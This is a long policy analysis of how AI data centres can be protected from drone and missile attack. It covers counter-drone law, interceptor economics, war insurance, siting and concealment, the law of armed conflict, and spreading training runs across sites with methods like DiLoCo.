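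Companies cannot legally jam drones because the Communications Act bans deliberate interference with licensed radio. Shooting at a drone can break the federal law against destroying aircraft. Until recently, only a few federal agencies were exempt. The SAFER SKIES Act, which became law on 18 December 2025, extended counter-drone powers to state and local police and prison services. Its implementing rules have applied to them since 1 July, according to Crowell & Moring's *DOJ and DHS Issue Interim Final Rule* (2026).

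Davis Wright Tremaine's *CTIA Seeks Reconsideration of Four C-UAS Actions* (2026) explains that police need one federal certificate to detect drones and another to stop them, and may use only approved equipment. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) gave them permission to jam drone signals for 180 days. CTIA, the wireless industry's trade group, challenged that decision in August, arguing that the FCC can't exempt police from a ban that Congress left in place. It also asked for safeguards against disrupting ordinary communications.

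Police can legally defend a data centre against drones, but the force nearest a rural campus probably isn't able to yet. By July only 46 agencies had staff trained to stop drones, because a single FBI centre in Alabama does all the training.

Some members of Congress want to give owners these powers too. A bill that Senator Tom Cotton introduced in April would let some private operators of critical facilities act against drones under federal oversight, CBS News reported. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Critical Infrastructure Airspace Defense Act* (2026), drafted in June, addresses the same gap. Neither bill seems to have become law. The annual defence bills for 2027 also contain many counter-drone provisions, according to Mondaq's *Drones And National Security* (2026), but Congress was still negotiating those bills in mid-November. The SAFER SKIES Act requires a report to Congress by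 18 December 2026. The report must cover how to extend these powers to infrastructure owners if police cannot fully protect their sites, according to AAAE's *Drone Mitigation Authorities Included for State and Local Law Enforcement*.

The European Union largely leaves rules on stopping drones to its member states, which generally allow only the police and armed forces to jam them or shoot them down. In the United Kingdom, deliberate radio interference is an offence under the Wireless Telegraphy Act 2006. A 2021 law gave police more powers over drones but did not give site owners any power to stop them.

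Russia has gone furthest in letting companies arm themselves. The authorities have allowed some to acquire radar, electronic warfare equipment and anti-aircraft systems, according to the Belarusian outlet Nasha Niva (2026). It is unclear whether any of those companies runs data centres.

| Equipment a company might want | United States | European Union | United Kingdom | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
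| Cameras, microphones, radar | Yes | Yes, within privacy and radio rules | Yes, within privacy and radio rules | Radar for some companies |
| Receivers that track drones by radio | Legally doubtful | Depends on the country | Restricted by interception law | Some companies |
| Jammers | No | Generally no | No | Some companies |
| Guns and interceptors | No | Generally no | No | Some companies |
| Patriot-type missile defence | Armed forces only | Armed forces only | Armed forces only | Armed forces only |

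### Why stopping 90 percent is not enough

Suppose that 20 drones attack a site and the defence stops each one with probability 0.9, independently of the others. These numbers are invented. On average 20 × 0.1 = 2 drones get through, and the chance that none does is

0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12.

A defence with a 90 percent chance of stopping each drone will let at least one through in about seven out of eight attacks by 20 drones. To have a 90 percent chance of stopping all 20, it would need a 99.5 percent chance of stopping each one.

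A second layer of defence helps a great deal. If interceptors stop 90 percent of the drones and guns stop 90 percent of the rest, only one drone in a hundred gets through, and the chance of stopping all 20 rises to 0.99²⁰, or about 82 percent. Over ten such attacks, the chance of stopping every drone falls to about 13 percent. Operators should expect some hits in a long war even with good defences, so their sites still need fire compartments, shelters and spare parts.

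Treating the two layers as independent can overstate the protection they give, because both may rely on the same radar and would fail together if it failed. A defence can also run out of interceptors. If the same site has one layer and only 15 interceptors, five drones meet no defence and an average of 1.5 of the other 15 get through, so the expected number of hits rises from 2 to 6.5.

### Costly interceptors and limited stocks

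A Patriot interceptor costs about $4 million, according to CBO estimates in Military Times' *Iran war has cost $38 billion, depleted two-thirds of US missile interceptors* (2026). If a long-range drone costs $50,000, the interceptor costs 80 times as much. When deciding whether to fire, the defender should compare the interceptor's cost with the cost of the damage it would prevent, although people often cite the drone's lower price as an argument against firing.

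Suppose a drone has an even chance of hitting something important, and a hit costs $100 million in repairs and lost computing. The expected loss is $50 million. A $4 million interceptor that works 90 percent of the time reduces that loss by $45 million, so it is well worth firing. It would be worth firing at any expected loss above about $4.4 million.

That reasoning holds only while the defender has interceptors to spare. An attacker could send 100 such drones for $5 million, and a battery with 40 interceptors would run out long before the last drone arrived. The defender then has to weigh the damage that a later weapon could do if the interceptor that would have stopped it has already been fired. So commanders try to save Patriots for ballistic missiles, which no cheap weapon can stop, and use guns, jammers and small interceptors against drones.

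The war with Iran has made this problem much worse for the United States. The National's *Why the US needs to rebuild its missile interceptor arsenal* (2026) cites CSIS estimates that the Patriot stock fell from 2,330 at the start of the war to fewer than 850 by the end of July, and the THAAD stock from 452 to about 250. CBO estimated that the combined stock of four interceptor types had fallen by between half and two-thirds since June 2025. The Pentagon does not publish its inventory, so both estimates rest on reported purchases and use. The White House says the military has more than enough munitions.

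Commanders have been acting as if interceptors were scarce. For much of August, American forces did not fire high-end missiles when Iran attacked oil tankers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. is running low on advanced defensive missiles* (2026). If crews fire two interceptors at each incoming missile, as they often do, 850 Patriots are enough for 425 missiles worldwide, but China has large numbers of ballistic and cruise missiles.

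Before the war, contractors made about 620 Patriot and 96 THAAD interceptors a year. At that rate, replacing roughly 1,480 Patriots would take about two years and five months, or longer if some of the new ones went to allies. CBO expects rebuilding the stocks of all four types to take at least five years, even if production rises. The Army has asked for money to buy 2,798 Patriots in fiscal year 2027, about four and a half times the pre-war yearly output, so most would arrive well after that year ends. Congress had not settled the Pentagon's 2027 budget by mid-November, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026).

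CSIS's *Renewed Iran War Would Test Diminished Interceptor Inventories* found that interception rates had been high but not perfect, and warned that low interceptor stocks may force commanders to take more risks. Cheaper equipment is also scarce. Brigadier General Matthew Ross, who heads the Pentagon's counter-drone task force, said demand was outstripping supply (Defense Daily, *DoD Counter-Drone Task Force Director Sees $30 Billion Annual Market By 2030*).

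### Whether data centres should have priority

A new Patriot battery with its missiles costs roughly $1 billion, less than 3 percent of the price of a gigawatt site. A leading developer could afford one but is not allowed to operate it. Every battery that guards a site is also unavailable to a base, city, power station or port.

The argument for protecting data centres is that they concentrate a lot of value in equipment that is slow to replace. Vogt and Kollars expect that a few dozen very large campuses could come to support a significant part of the economy, and that military planners will have to consider how to defend them. The armed forces also increasingly depend on commercial computing, so losing it could weaken them during a war.

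There are also strong arguments for defending the other sites that need air defence. An attack on an undefended city can kill thousands of people, while few people work inside a data centre and copies of its model weights can survive elsewhere. A power station supplies hospitals as well as chips, and even a well-defended campus can't run without electricity. Air bases and ports can decide the first weeks of a war, but a training run may not produce anything useful for months. Air defence batteries also attract attacks. Iran destroyed a THAAD radar during the war, and a launcher beside a commercial campus would make it easier for an enemy to call the campus a military target.

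A site's claim to air defence depends largely on how soon the country needs its computing. A site that runs finished models for the armed forces has a better claim in a short war than one training next year's model. If the war lasts years and new chips are hard to get, the training site's claim becomes stronger.

Patriot batteries look like a poor use of a scarce weapon at sites deep inside the United States, because the missiles they stop are unlikely to reach those sites. Detection equipment and trained police who can respond quickly would do more good. In the Gulf or Taiwan, ballistic and cruise missiles are a realistic threat, but it would still be hard to justify giving a data centre its own Patriot battery while nearby cities and bases lack cover.

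### Who has the duty to protect a site

American policy divides critical infrastructure into 16 sectors, each with a federal agency responsible for it. Data centres have no sector of their own and fall under several, so no single agency leads the response to an attack on a data centre. The American Security Project wants AI data centres to become the seventeenth sector, under the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA).

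Witnesses at a House Homeland Security subcommittee hearing on 29 April 2026 also asked the federal government to do more. Mark Montgomery, a retired rear admiral, said the resilience of data centres deserved as much attention as the debates about building them. Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Confront Rising Cyber and Physical Security Threats* (2026) reported that the administration had shown no sign of wanting security rules specifically for data centres. A partial government shutdown had stopped CISA's work on how data centre failures could spread to other sectors.

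Designation would probably do less against drones than its supporters hope. It would bring a lead agency, common standards and better incident reporting, but the owners of American power stations still can't jam drones, even though their sector has been designated for years.

Other countries have gone further in their formal policies. The United Kingdom designated data centres as critical national infrastructure in September 2024, which brings government support in an emergency but does not guarantee air defence. The EU's NIS2 directive requires companies that sell data-centre services to manage physical as well as digital risks. It does not count a company's in-house data centre as such a service, so a developer that trains only its own models on its own site may not be covered by that part of the law.

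Russia makes owners responsible for protecting their facilities. Decree No. 604, which President Putin signed on 24 August 2026, lets the state temporarily take over critical facilities whose owners fail to protect them from drones or to rebuild them after an attack, according to the Associated Press' *Putin decree lets Russia take control of infrastructure damaged in Ukrainian drone* (2026). Morgan Lewis' *Russia’s President Adopts New Decree on Forced Takeover of Businesses* (2026) explains that the decree uses a mechanism the government created in 2023 to take over assets of investors from "unfriendly" countries. The mechanism now applies to Russian owners as well.

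Putin has signed a decree that allows the state to seize businesses hit by drone strikes, a measure that experts quoted by Poukhli (2026) called "hybrid nationalisation". The Insider (2026) reported that the decree covers communications facilities and that its list of facilities is open-ended. According to Antoniuk, it also affects data centres, especially those that serve government agencies and banks.

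The threat of seizure gives owners a reason to put up nets and barriers, which they can do themselves. It is much less reasonable to blame them for failing to shoot down drones that have flown past the army's air defences. Before the decree, Russian companies had asked the government for clear rules on who pays for protection against drones. An owner who fears losing a site may also invest less in it.

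Most American public money for counter-drone work goes to public agencies. SecurityInfoWatch's *2026 Safer Skies Act Paves the Way for Drone Defense* describes $500 million in federal funds for 2026 and 2027, intended immediately for the football World Cup. HSToday's *Safer Skies at All Levels* lists police, fire and emergency services among those eligible. The American Security Project estimates that data centres need at least $2 billion more in cyber and physical defences by 2030. That is less than $700,000 for each of the nearly 3,000 American data centres planned or under construction in late 2025, which might pay for cameras and fences but not for air defence.

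A sensible division would be for the company to pay for detection and barriers, and for the state to operate anything that jams or shoots. The company could also pay for police stationed at its site, since it gets most of the benefit.

No legal framework defines what the US government owes American-owned sites abroad, according to the American Security Project. CSIS argues that Washington should declare that it will treat an attack on critical American companies' assets as an attack on the United States, and should share intelligence with those companies sooner. Such a threat costs less than interceptors, but it would commit the United States to defending sites that companies chose for cheap energy. It would also have had little force when Iran hit Amazon's sites, because Iran was already at war with the United States.

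### War insurance

Commercial property insurance usually excludes war, so owners have to buy separate cover. Axios' *Data centers emerge as targets in warfare's AI era* reported that after the strikes in the Gulf, Joe Dominguez, chief executive of the power company Constellation, asked who would insure a $20 billion facility there that a $5,000 drone could take out. He exaggerated what one drone can do to a site that size, but insurers have to consider many drones and repeated attacks.

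If a $38 billion site has a 1-in-200 chance of total loss in a given year, an annual premium that covers only the expected loss is $190 million. If a crisis raises the risk to 1 in 20, the premium rises to $1.9 billion. Both probabilities are invented, and nobody has enough history to estimate the real ones well.

Private insurers limit how much war risk they accept in one region because one war could destroy ten insured sites in a week and produce $380 billion of claims. Fire risk is easier to spread because fires at different sites are mostly independent. A large training site may need more war cover than private insurers will sell at any price.

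An owner with war cover may also have to argue with its insurer about what counts as war. After the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack, which the United States blamed on Russia, insurers cited a war exclusion and refused to pay the drug company Merck. A New Jersey appeals court ruled against the insurers in 2023. A drone attack by an unknown person in a nearby field could lead to a similar dispute. The US government's backstop for terrorism insurance would help only if officials certified the attack as terrorism, and it generally excludes acts that are part of a war declared by Congress.

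CSIS suggests the government could act as a backup insurer if private policies leave a gap. The United States did something similar in 1942, when it set up the War Damage Corporation to insure property against enemy attack and had private insurers sell the policies. A modern version could require owners to install barriers and detection equipment and keep copies elsewhere before they qualify. It would limit the financial loss, but a payout can't replace chips or transformers if nobody has them in stock.

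## Where to build: distance, concealment and shared military use

A site that few weapons can reach needs less concrete and fewer interceptors, and it costs less to insure. Developers could often choose such places, because a training site doesn't have to be near its users, but they mostly build where they can get electricity soonest.

### What decides location in peacetime

In some parts of the United States, getting power and a grid connection for a large site can take years, although American waits are among the shortest in the world, according to Brookings. Permits, environmental reviews, and shortages of equipment and skilled builders add to the delay. Local opposition is growing. Some counties have suspended new data centres, and bills for statewide moratoriums are advancing in several states.

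Distance from users matters much less for training. Light covers about 200,000 kilometres a second in optical fibre, so putting a site 2,000 kilometres from its engineers adds a delay of only 10 milliseconds each way.

Developers fear delay most. Epoch AI reports that the record computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. At that pace, it would grow 3.3-fold while a developer waited an extra year for a safer location.

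The commercial reasons for choosing a site partly match the wartime ones. Cheap land and energy are mostly in the countryside, where companies plan 67 percent of new American facilities, according to the Modern War Institute analysis. But developers also cluster along the same power lines and fibre routes. Of the 96 AI data centres that Epoch AI covers worldwide, 14 are in Texas. Most of Texas runs on its own grid, which has few links to neighbouring grids, and a long failure of that grid could interrupt several rival developers at once.

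### How much capacity sits in a few places

The 96 sites together have 15.1 gigawatts of IT power, and the five largest have 3.9 gigawatts, or 26 percent. In September, when the database covered 86 sites, those sites held an estimated 44 percent of the world's AI computing. If computing is roughly proportional to power, the top five probably account for a little over a tenth of the world total. Four of them are in the United States and the fifth is in Malaysia. These figures change quickly. Another edition of the list, with 99 sites, puts Colossus 2 first with Epoch AI's estimate of 1,246 megawatts, a third more than in the 96-site edition.

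Five sites hold a tenth of the world's capacity. A single developer's capacity can be far more concentrated, because its largest training run may depend on one campus.

About 72 percent of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Smuggling makes the Chinese total uncertain. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips by the end of 2025, roughly a third of China's computing power. That implies China has about 2 million H100-equivalents in total, while the Colossus 2 data center alone now has at least 1.1 million.

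Researchers know much less about individual Chinese sites. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes one in Inner Mongolia with 170 megawatts of IT power and about 81,000 H100-equivalents, or 7 percent of Colossus 2's computing capacity. Globaia's *The Build-out* notes that only three of the 86 sites in the September database were Chinese, because open sources reveal little about other sites in China. The country may have larger sites that nobody outside it has measured.

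### Building at home: inland, rural or on a base

Distance from the border gives a site's operators time to react. Suppose radar detects an attack at the border and the site is 1,000 kilometres inland. A long-range drone flying at 180 kilometres an hour would take about five and a half hours to arrive, and a cruise missile at 900 kilometres an hour would take 67 minutes. Either would leave time for an orderly shutdown. A ballistic missile would cover the distance in about ten minutes, which may be enough to save a checkpoint but not much more. Distance gives no warning of small drones that an agent launches from a nearby field.

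Building far from cities reduces the number of bystanders an attack could hurt and makes it easier for guards to notice strangers. But a remote site may depend on a single power corridor, and the nearest fire brigade may be small and an hour away. An attacker who wants to avoid killing civilians may also find a remote site more tempting than one in a suburb.

In July 2025 the US Department of Energy chose four of its sites for AI data centres, and the US Air Force later invited companies to lease land on several bases. Bases have fences and armed guards, and the armed forces can legally stop drones over many of their installations. But in a war with a peer adversary, a base may be among the first targets, and weapons aimed at its runway could damage a nearby data centre.

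Building on military land also makes arms control harder. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, advise against putting AI data centres in sensitive military facilities because foreign inspectors would struggle to get in. Federal land that a civilian agency owns and already guards looks like the better compromise, because it offers some of the security of a military site without placing the data centre beside bombers or missile batteries.

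### Russia's west and China's

Russian data centres show the risk of building near customers. Antoniuk reports that most of the capacity is around Moscow and St Petersburg, and the three Yandex sites that drones struck in October are all within a little over 300 kilometres of Moscow. Russian companies were considering moving data east of the Urals as early as 2023, partly because of drone attacks on Moscow.

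That move would have protected them well from the drones of 2023. Ukraine has since struck refineries, airports and warehouses much deeper inside Russia. Drone range has grown within a few years, and a data centre can stand for decades. Distance still helps the defender somewhat, because a drone that flies further has to carry more fuel and less explosive, and passes more air defences.

China began moving computing away from its coast for economic reasons. Its "Eastern Data, Western Computing" project, launched in 2022, steers new data centres towards regions such as Inner Mongolia, Ningxia, Gansu and Guizhou, where land and electricity are cheaper. Work that needs quick replies stays near the eastern cities, while training and storage can go west. *More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) gives the project's goal as 300 exaflops of national computing capacity in 2025, counted in 32-bit arithmetic.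 That goal covers many kinds of computing across the whole country, so it doesn't show how much AI training has moved west.

The policy is likely to move Chinese training further from American forces in the Pacific, but it also concentrates the new sites in a few hubs that depend on shared transmission lines and long fibre routes to the coast. Some of the western provinces are less remote than the word "western" suggests, with parts of Inner Mongolia only a few hundred kilometres from Beijing.

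### The case for and against building abroad

American developers consider foreign sites mainly because of shortages at home. Some governments offer plentiful energy, quick permits and large subsidies, and the Gulf states can also invest their sovereign wealth in the developers. If the American grid can't supply a new site for years, a developer may have to build it abroad or not at all.

There are also political and military arguments for building abroad. The United Arab Emirates agreed to cut its AI ties with China and to invest in data centres in the United States in return for American chips. Sites on another continent would survive a disaster that affected only the American grid. An attack on a site in a NATO country could bring that country and its allies into the war, which might deter an attacker.

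But Brookings lists risks of building abroad that don't arise at home. A host government can legally compel companies to hand over data or change how they operate. It can use its control over an expensive site as leverage in an unrelated dispute. Foreign spies may find it easier to steal chips or model weights, and the United States may have to take on new commitments to defend the site. Brookings compares this danger with the world's dependence on chip factories in Taiwan, and notes that no agreement with a host state can guarantee a site's physical safety.

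The paper sets out a research agenda without concluding whether the benefits outweigh the risks. It gives at least as much space to the risks as to the benefits, although Google, which builds data centres in many countries, helped fund the project through its philanthropic arm.

The dangers vary greatly among friendly countries. Norway has cheap hydropower, a cool climate and NATO membership, and Google is building an 840-megawatt campus there. According to the Modern War Institute analysis, Russia may look for ways to threaten northern European sites through hostile acts short of open war. The analysis suggests that China might try to capture new AI sites in Taiwan intact. It describes a direct Chinese attack as hard to imagine in Johor, the Malaysian region that hosts the world's fifth-largest AI site, but suggests that Beijing might use diplomatic pressure to deny American companies access.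 An American developer could then lose the whole site even if it were undamaged.

| Location | What it helps with | What remains or gets worse |
|---|---|---|
| Deep inland at home | Short-range missiles, and warning of slower weapons | Agents with small drones, intercontinental missiles |
| Far from cities | Fewer civilians at risk, strangers easier to notice | Thin power supply, distant fire crews and police |
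| Military base | Intruders and small drones | The base may itself be a target |
| Ally far from the rival | Shortages and grid failures at home | The host's laws, leverage and limited air defences |
| Gulf states | Shortages of power, permits and capital | Drones and missiles from close range |

It makes sense to put much more inference than training abroad, because a lost inference site is easier to replace. The largest training clusters should stay at home or with allies out of easy range, unless the wait for power becomes very long. Even then, the developer should be able to continue without the foreign site.

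### The Emirati campus

The largest test of the overseas argument is in Abu Dhabi, where the Emirates planned a 5-gigawatt AI campus on 26 square kilometres with American partners including OpenAI, Oracle and Nvidia. Five gigawatts is about a quarter of the total power, including cooling, of all 96 sites in Epoch AI's database.

The government is now rethinking the plan, according to Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, published on 11 September. Four of its six sources said the project would probably become a network of data centres across the country. Officials are considering underground halls, and perhaps mountain sites for the most sensitive data, such as the military's. They also plan interceptors and jammers, and probably blast-resistant concrete and extra backup power and cooling.

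All six sources were anonymous. G42, the Emirati company leading the project, said work was going to plan and that it was continuously reviewing the details. Reuters could not determine how close the authorities were to a decision, or how the changes would affect cost and schedule. The first phase, a $30 billion one-gigawatt cluster, seems likely to go ahead at the original site with added protection. Its first 200 megawatts were due this year.

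That site is near an air base that hosts American troops and that Iran attacked during the war. The location may have been convenient in peacetime, but it puts the country's most expensive computing beside one of the most obvious military targets for Iran.

Spreading the rest of the project over the Emirates would stop one attack from disabling everything, but every part of the country would still be within range of Iranian missiles. The mountains in the north and north-east are closer to Iran than Abu Dhabi is. Dispersal also makes air defence more expensive. A defender with 200 interceptors could use them all to guard one campus, but would have only 40 for each of five distant sites. Splitting the project also makes it harder to use all the chips in one training run.

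The new plan looks sensible for inference and government services, which could continue after the loss of one site. It does much less for frontier training, where the Emirates' main problem is how close they are to Iran.

### What gives a site away

Distance might matter less if the enemy couldn't find the site. Most research on hiding data centres is about treaty verification, and whether a state could break an agreement by training AI in secret. The same evidence shows what an attacker could learn.

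Large campuses are easy to see from above. The three sites that Epoch AI measured cover between 0.39 and 11 square kilometres each. Observers can estimate a site's power use partly from the number and type of cooling units outside. Permits and company announcements supply many of the remaining details. Epoch AI's public database covered its first 13 American sites in November 2025 and 96 sites worldwide within about a year. A state intelligence service with its own satellites and spies should be able to find more.

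The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* treats satellite images as an independent check on what companies publish. Infrared images also show heat, which can help distinguish an operating hall from an empty one. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests checking suppliers' records as well, since a data centre needs many specialised components besides chips. A secret buyer would have to hide orders placed with several companies for switchgear, pumps and chillers.

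Power use is a weaker clue to the kind of work inside. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) cites an experiment in which a probe clamped around a chip's power cables distinguished training from other work with 97 percent accuracy. At the meter for a whole site, the main sign is the regular power swing of synchronous training, often about once a second, but this is harder to detect than at the chip. Batteries that smooth the swings for the grid could make them even harder to detect.

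Outsiders may find the building without learning what it does. Epoch AI says in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* that even a perfect analysis of a data centre may not reveal who uses it. A developer with several large sites could keep secret which one is running its most important job, although an insider could still reveal it. Keeping this secret costs far less than hiding a campus, and it could make an attacker hit the wrong site or have to hit more of them.

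### How large a site could stay hidden

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates that outsiders can usually detect sites as small as about 10,000 H100-equivalents, or 10 megawatts, if nobody tries to hide them. A site that size normally needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which look odd on a building of only 2,000 square metres. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use the same kind of chiller as a hospital or hotel, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre container.

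The estimate rests largely on one open study that used software to examine satellite images. The software found every data centre above 10 megawatts in the sample and missed all four below that size. Four misses are too few to establish a threshold, and intelligence agencies can probably do better. Electricity records would help them only a little with sites near 10 megawatts, because between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide use more than that, and cryptocurrency mines and some factories have similarly steady demand.

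Deliberate concealment raises the limit. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody can rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though hiding one at the upper end would be difficult. They set a rough upper bound by counting chips. Of 20.2 million chips produced, researchers can trace 15.7 million to an owner and could probably trace many of the rest, which leaves about a million unaccounted for. A hidden cluster could not be larger than that, and would be much smaller in practice because the missing chips are unlikely to have one owner.

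The type of chip also affects how much power a hidden cluster needs. Huawei's Inner Mongolian site uses about 2.1 kilowatts for each H100-equivalent, and Colossus 2 uses about 0.85. A hidden cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents would therefore need about 210 megawatts with Huawei's chips but only 85 with the newer American ones. Export controls make it harder for China to hide computing both by limiting its supply and by leaving it with chips that need more power.

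Even 100,000 H100-equivalents is less than a tenth of Colossus 2. A state could use a hidden cluster of that size as a reserve after an attack, to run existing models or continue smaller training runs, but it could not hide one of the largest sites. Several smaller sites working together might do more. Scher and Thiergart estimate that a state could probably hide 5,000-chip clusters, each needing about 6 megawatts, so they recommend that inspectors track chips instead of buildings.

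An American developer would find any of this hard, because it needs local permits and answers to investors, and its employees can change jobs. A Chinese state project could hide more. Secrecy about a location may not last anyway. In April, Iran's armed forces released a video with a map that claimed to show the Emirati campus, whose location was not public at the time. Two people familiar with the project later confirmed its location to Reuters. Hiding sites could also undermine deterrence between rival states that need to know where each other's computing is.

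### Under the sea and in orbit

Drones can't reach an undersea data centre, and seawater can cool it cheaply. Microsoft kept a module of 864 servers on the seabed off Scotland from 2018 to 2020, and less than 1 percent of them failed, about an eighth of the rate on land. Microsoft ended the project in 2024. A Chinese company now runs commercial undersea modules, but no undersea project comes close to the size of a large training cluster.

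*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examines a training run on 100,000 H100-equivalents, which would need 150 to 200 megawatts of power and 75 to 100 sealed underwater pods. Power and cooling look manageable. Repairs are the main problem. Staff at a large cluster constantly clean and reseat optical connections, and a crew currently has to raise the whole pod to do that.

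Satellites probably couldn't detect the heat of a working underwater cluster, but observers could notice its construction because only about 20 to 30 ships in the world can lay the heavy power cables. The pods would also be vulnerable to loud underwater sound, which can disrupt hard drives, and it would be hard to prove who attacked them, as it was after explosions wrecked the Nord Stream gas pipelines in 2022. Teague and colleagues conclude that a state would do better to disguise the cluster as an ordinary industrial building or put it in a mine.

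SpaceX and Google have both proposed solar-powered data centres in orbit. In a vacuum, these could shed heat only by radiating it. A panel at 60 degrees Celsius radiates about 1,250 watts per square metre, counting both sides, so a gigawatt of computing needs at least 0.8 square kilometres of radiators, plus about 3 square kilometres of solar panels. Observers on the ground can easily track objects of that size. Engineers would have to split the system among many satellites, which would make it harder to destroy with one missile but also harder to link into a training cluster. The United States, Russia, China and India have all shown that they can destroy satellites. Operators also couldn't send a technician to replace a failed chip. Neither orbit nor the seabed looks like a practical refuge for frontier training in the next few years.

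### When the law of war allows an attack

The main treaty rules on what an attacker may strike are in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977. An attacker may strike a building only if it is a military objective, meaning that it makes an "effective contribution to military action" through its nature, location, purpose or use, and that destroying it offers a "definite military advantage" in the circumstances at the time. China, Russia, Ukraine and the United Arab Emirates are parties to the protocol. The United States is not, but its military manual uses a similar test.

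A data centre that processes drone footage for an army clearly meets the first condition, while one that trains a general-purpose model for office workers does not. A site training a model that a defence ministry has ordered but won't receive for a year might also meet the condition, because "purpose" covers intended future use. The attacker would still have to show a definite advantage, not just a hope of slowing the enemy some day. If there is doubt about whether a normally civilian building has a military use, the protocol requires the attacker to treat it as civilian.

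The United States takes a wider view than most countries of what can be a military objective, and includes an enemy's war-sustaining industries, such as oil exports that pay for an army. On that view, an AI site that supports a large part of an economy could qualify even without a military customer. An American government that relied on this argument would find it harder to object when an enemy applied it to American data centres.

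An attack on a military objective is still illegal if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. The attacker must also take feasible precautions, such as checking the target and choosing a time when few people are inside. Lawyers disagree about how much indirect harm to count. If a cloud site serves hospitals, most would include foreseeable deaths caused by the hospitals' systems failing, but it is less clear how to count a day without card payments.

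Once a remote training site counts as a military objective, the rule on civilian harm protects it very little, because it has few staff, no neighbours and no civilian services, such as hospital records, that depend on it. A busy cloud site in a city is more likely to have a military customer, but an attack on it would do much more harm to civilians.

Iranian state media said that the Revolutionary Guard hit the Amazon site in Bahrain because the site supported American military and intelligence work, according to Brookings. That would be a relevant reason if it were true, but outsiders can't check it. Iran also declared 18 technology companies to be legitimate military targets, but the law applies to each building and its use. Owning one site with a military customer doesn't make a company's other sites lawful targets.

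These rules govern how states fight once a war has begun. Outside a war, the United Nations Charter forbids force except in self-defence or with the Security Council's approval. Most governments extend self-defence no further than imminent attacks, so it would very probably be illegal to strike a training site because its owner might one day become too powerful.

### Whether separating military work helps

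Under the protocol, governments must keep military objectives away from civilians and civilian buildings as far as feasible. For a cloud company, that could mean serving the armed forces from separate buildings with their own power and network. The military building is then a lawful target, but the civilian one beside it normally is not, although the attacker may count some damage to it as incidental. If both kinds of work share one building, the whole building may become a lawful target.

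Keeping military work out of civilian data centers can reduce the danger of attack only if the attacker knows about the separation and believes it. Software can move work from one building to another within minutes, and an outsider can't see which customer is using a rack. A government could also take over civilian chips once a war starts, so an enemy may treat them as a military reserve from the beginning. Inspectors could confirm the separation in peacetime, but they would probably leave before the first strike.

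Some attackers also want to hit civilian sites because they are valuable. Iran wanted to hurt American companies and pressure the Gulf states, and moving the Pentagon's work elsewhere would not have removed those motives. A major power trying to stop a rival from building a more powerful model would target the training cluster whether or not the military used it.

Separating military from civilian computing is still worth paying for where the armed forces use finished models, because dedicated buildings are affordable and spare civilians some of the harm in an attack. The Emirati idea of putting military data inside mountains would provide this separation. Separation is much less useful for a frontier training run, because the same model may later serve both banks and armies, and nobody can divide the run into a civilian and a military half.

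## Spreading a training run over several sites and keeping copies

A developer can spread a training run over several sites so that the loss of one doesn't end it. Engineers have shown that this works for small and medium-sized models. No published frontier run seems to have kept going after losing a whole site.

### Why ordinary training needs fast links

In ordinary training, chips exchange gradients after every step, and these contain one number for each of the model's weights. At 16 bits per number, a model with a trillion weights produces 16 trillion bits per step. A link of 100 gigabits per second between two sites would take 160 seconds to carry them. If each step took 20 seconds, as in Meta's system, the chips would spend almost 90 percent of their time waiting.

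Ordinary training is far too slow to be practical over home internet connections. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that training a model with 671 billion weights this way would take about 5,000 years over links of 60 megabits per second.

One solution is to build much faster links between sites. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes a hypothetical training run using 10 gigawatts across 23 sites, connected by 4,800 kilometres of new fibre. The model has 72 trillion weights, and each step takes about five seconds. To exchange gradients in under a quarter of a second, neighbouring sites need links of 6 petabits per second, 30 times the capacity of a large transatlantic cable. Distance adds little delay, because a signal crosses the whole network in 24 milliseconds. The fibre and switches would cost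 about $410 million, less than 1 percent of the cost of building the data centres.

Companies have begun to do this on a smaller scale. According to Epoch AI, Google trained Gemini 2.5 across several neighbouring buildings, and Nvidia tested training a 340-billion-weight model across two data centres 1,000 kilometres apart. Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* describes "a network of sites supporting that one job". But Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) says the same network also lets the company move many kinds of work between sites, so it is unclear how often a single training run spans them.

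Fast fibre between sites helps a developer that can't get enough power in one place, but it does little to help a run survive an attack, because every site still has to finish every step. If a run needs all 23 sites and each works 99 percent of the time, independently of the others, all of them work at once only 79 percent of the time (0.99²³). Epoch AI acknowledges that the links add points of failure, and expects companies to prefer single large campuses as long as they can find enough power.

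### How DiLoCo works

The other solution is to exchange data less often. Researchers at Google DeepMind published the best-known method, DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication), in 2023. A round of training goes as follows:

1. Every site starts with the same complete copy of the model.
2. Each site trains on its own share of the data for a fixed number of steps, say 100, without contacting the others.
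3. Each site subtracts its new weights from the ones it started with. The difference sums up what it learned in those steps.
4. The sites exchange their differences and average them.
5. Every site applies the average to the starting weights, and the next round begins from that new common copy.

With *M* sites, the combined update is

Δ = (1/*M*) × [(θ − θ₁) + (θ − θ₂) + … + (θ − θ_M)],

where θ stands for the common starting weights and θ₁ to θ_M for the weights at each site after its solo steps. Suppose one weight starts at 2.00 and four sites end the round at 1.90, 1.94, 1.86 and 1.90. The differences are 0.10, 0.06, 0.14 and 0.10, and their average is 0.10, so plain averaging would move the weight to 1.90. DiLoCo also adds momentum, which pushes the weight a little further if earlier rounds moved it in the same direction. This works much better than plain averaging.

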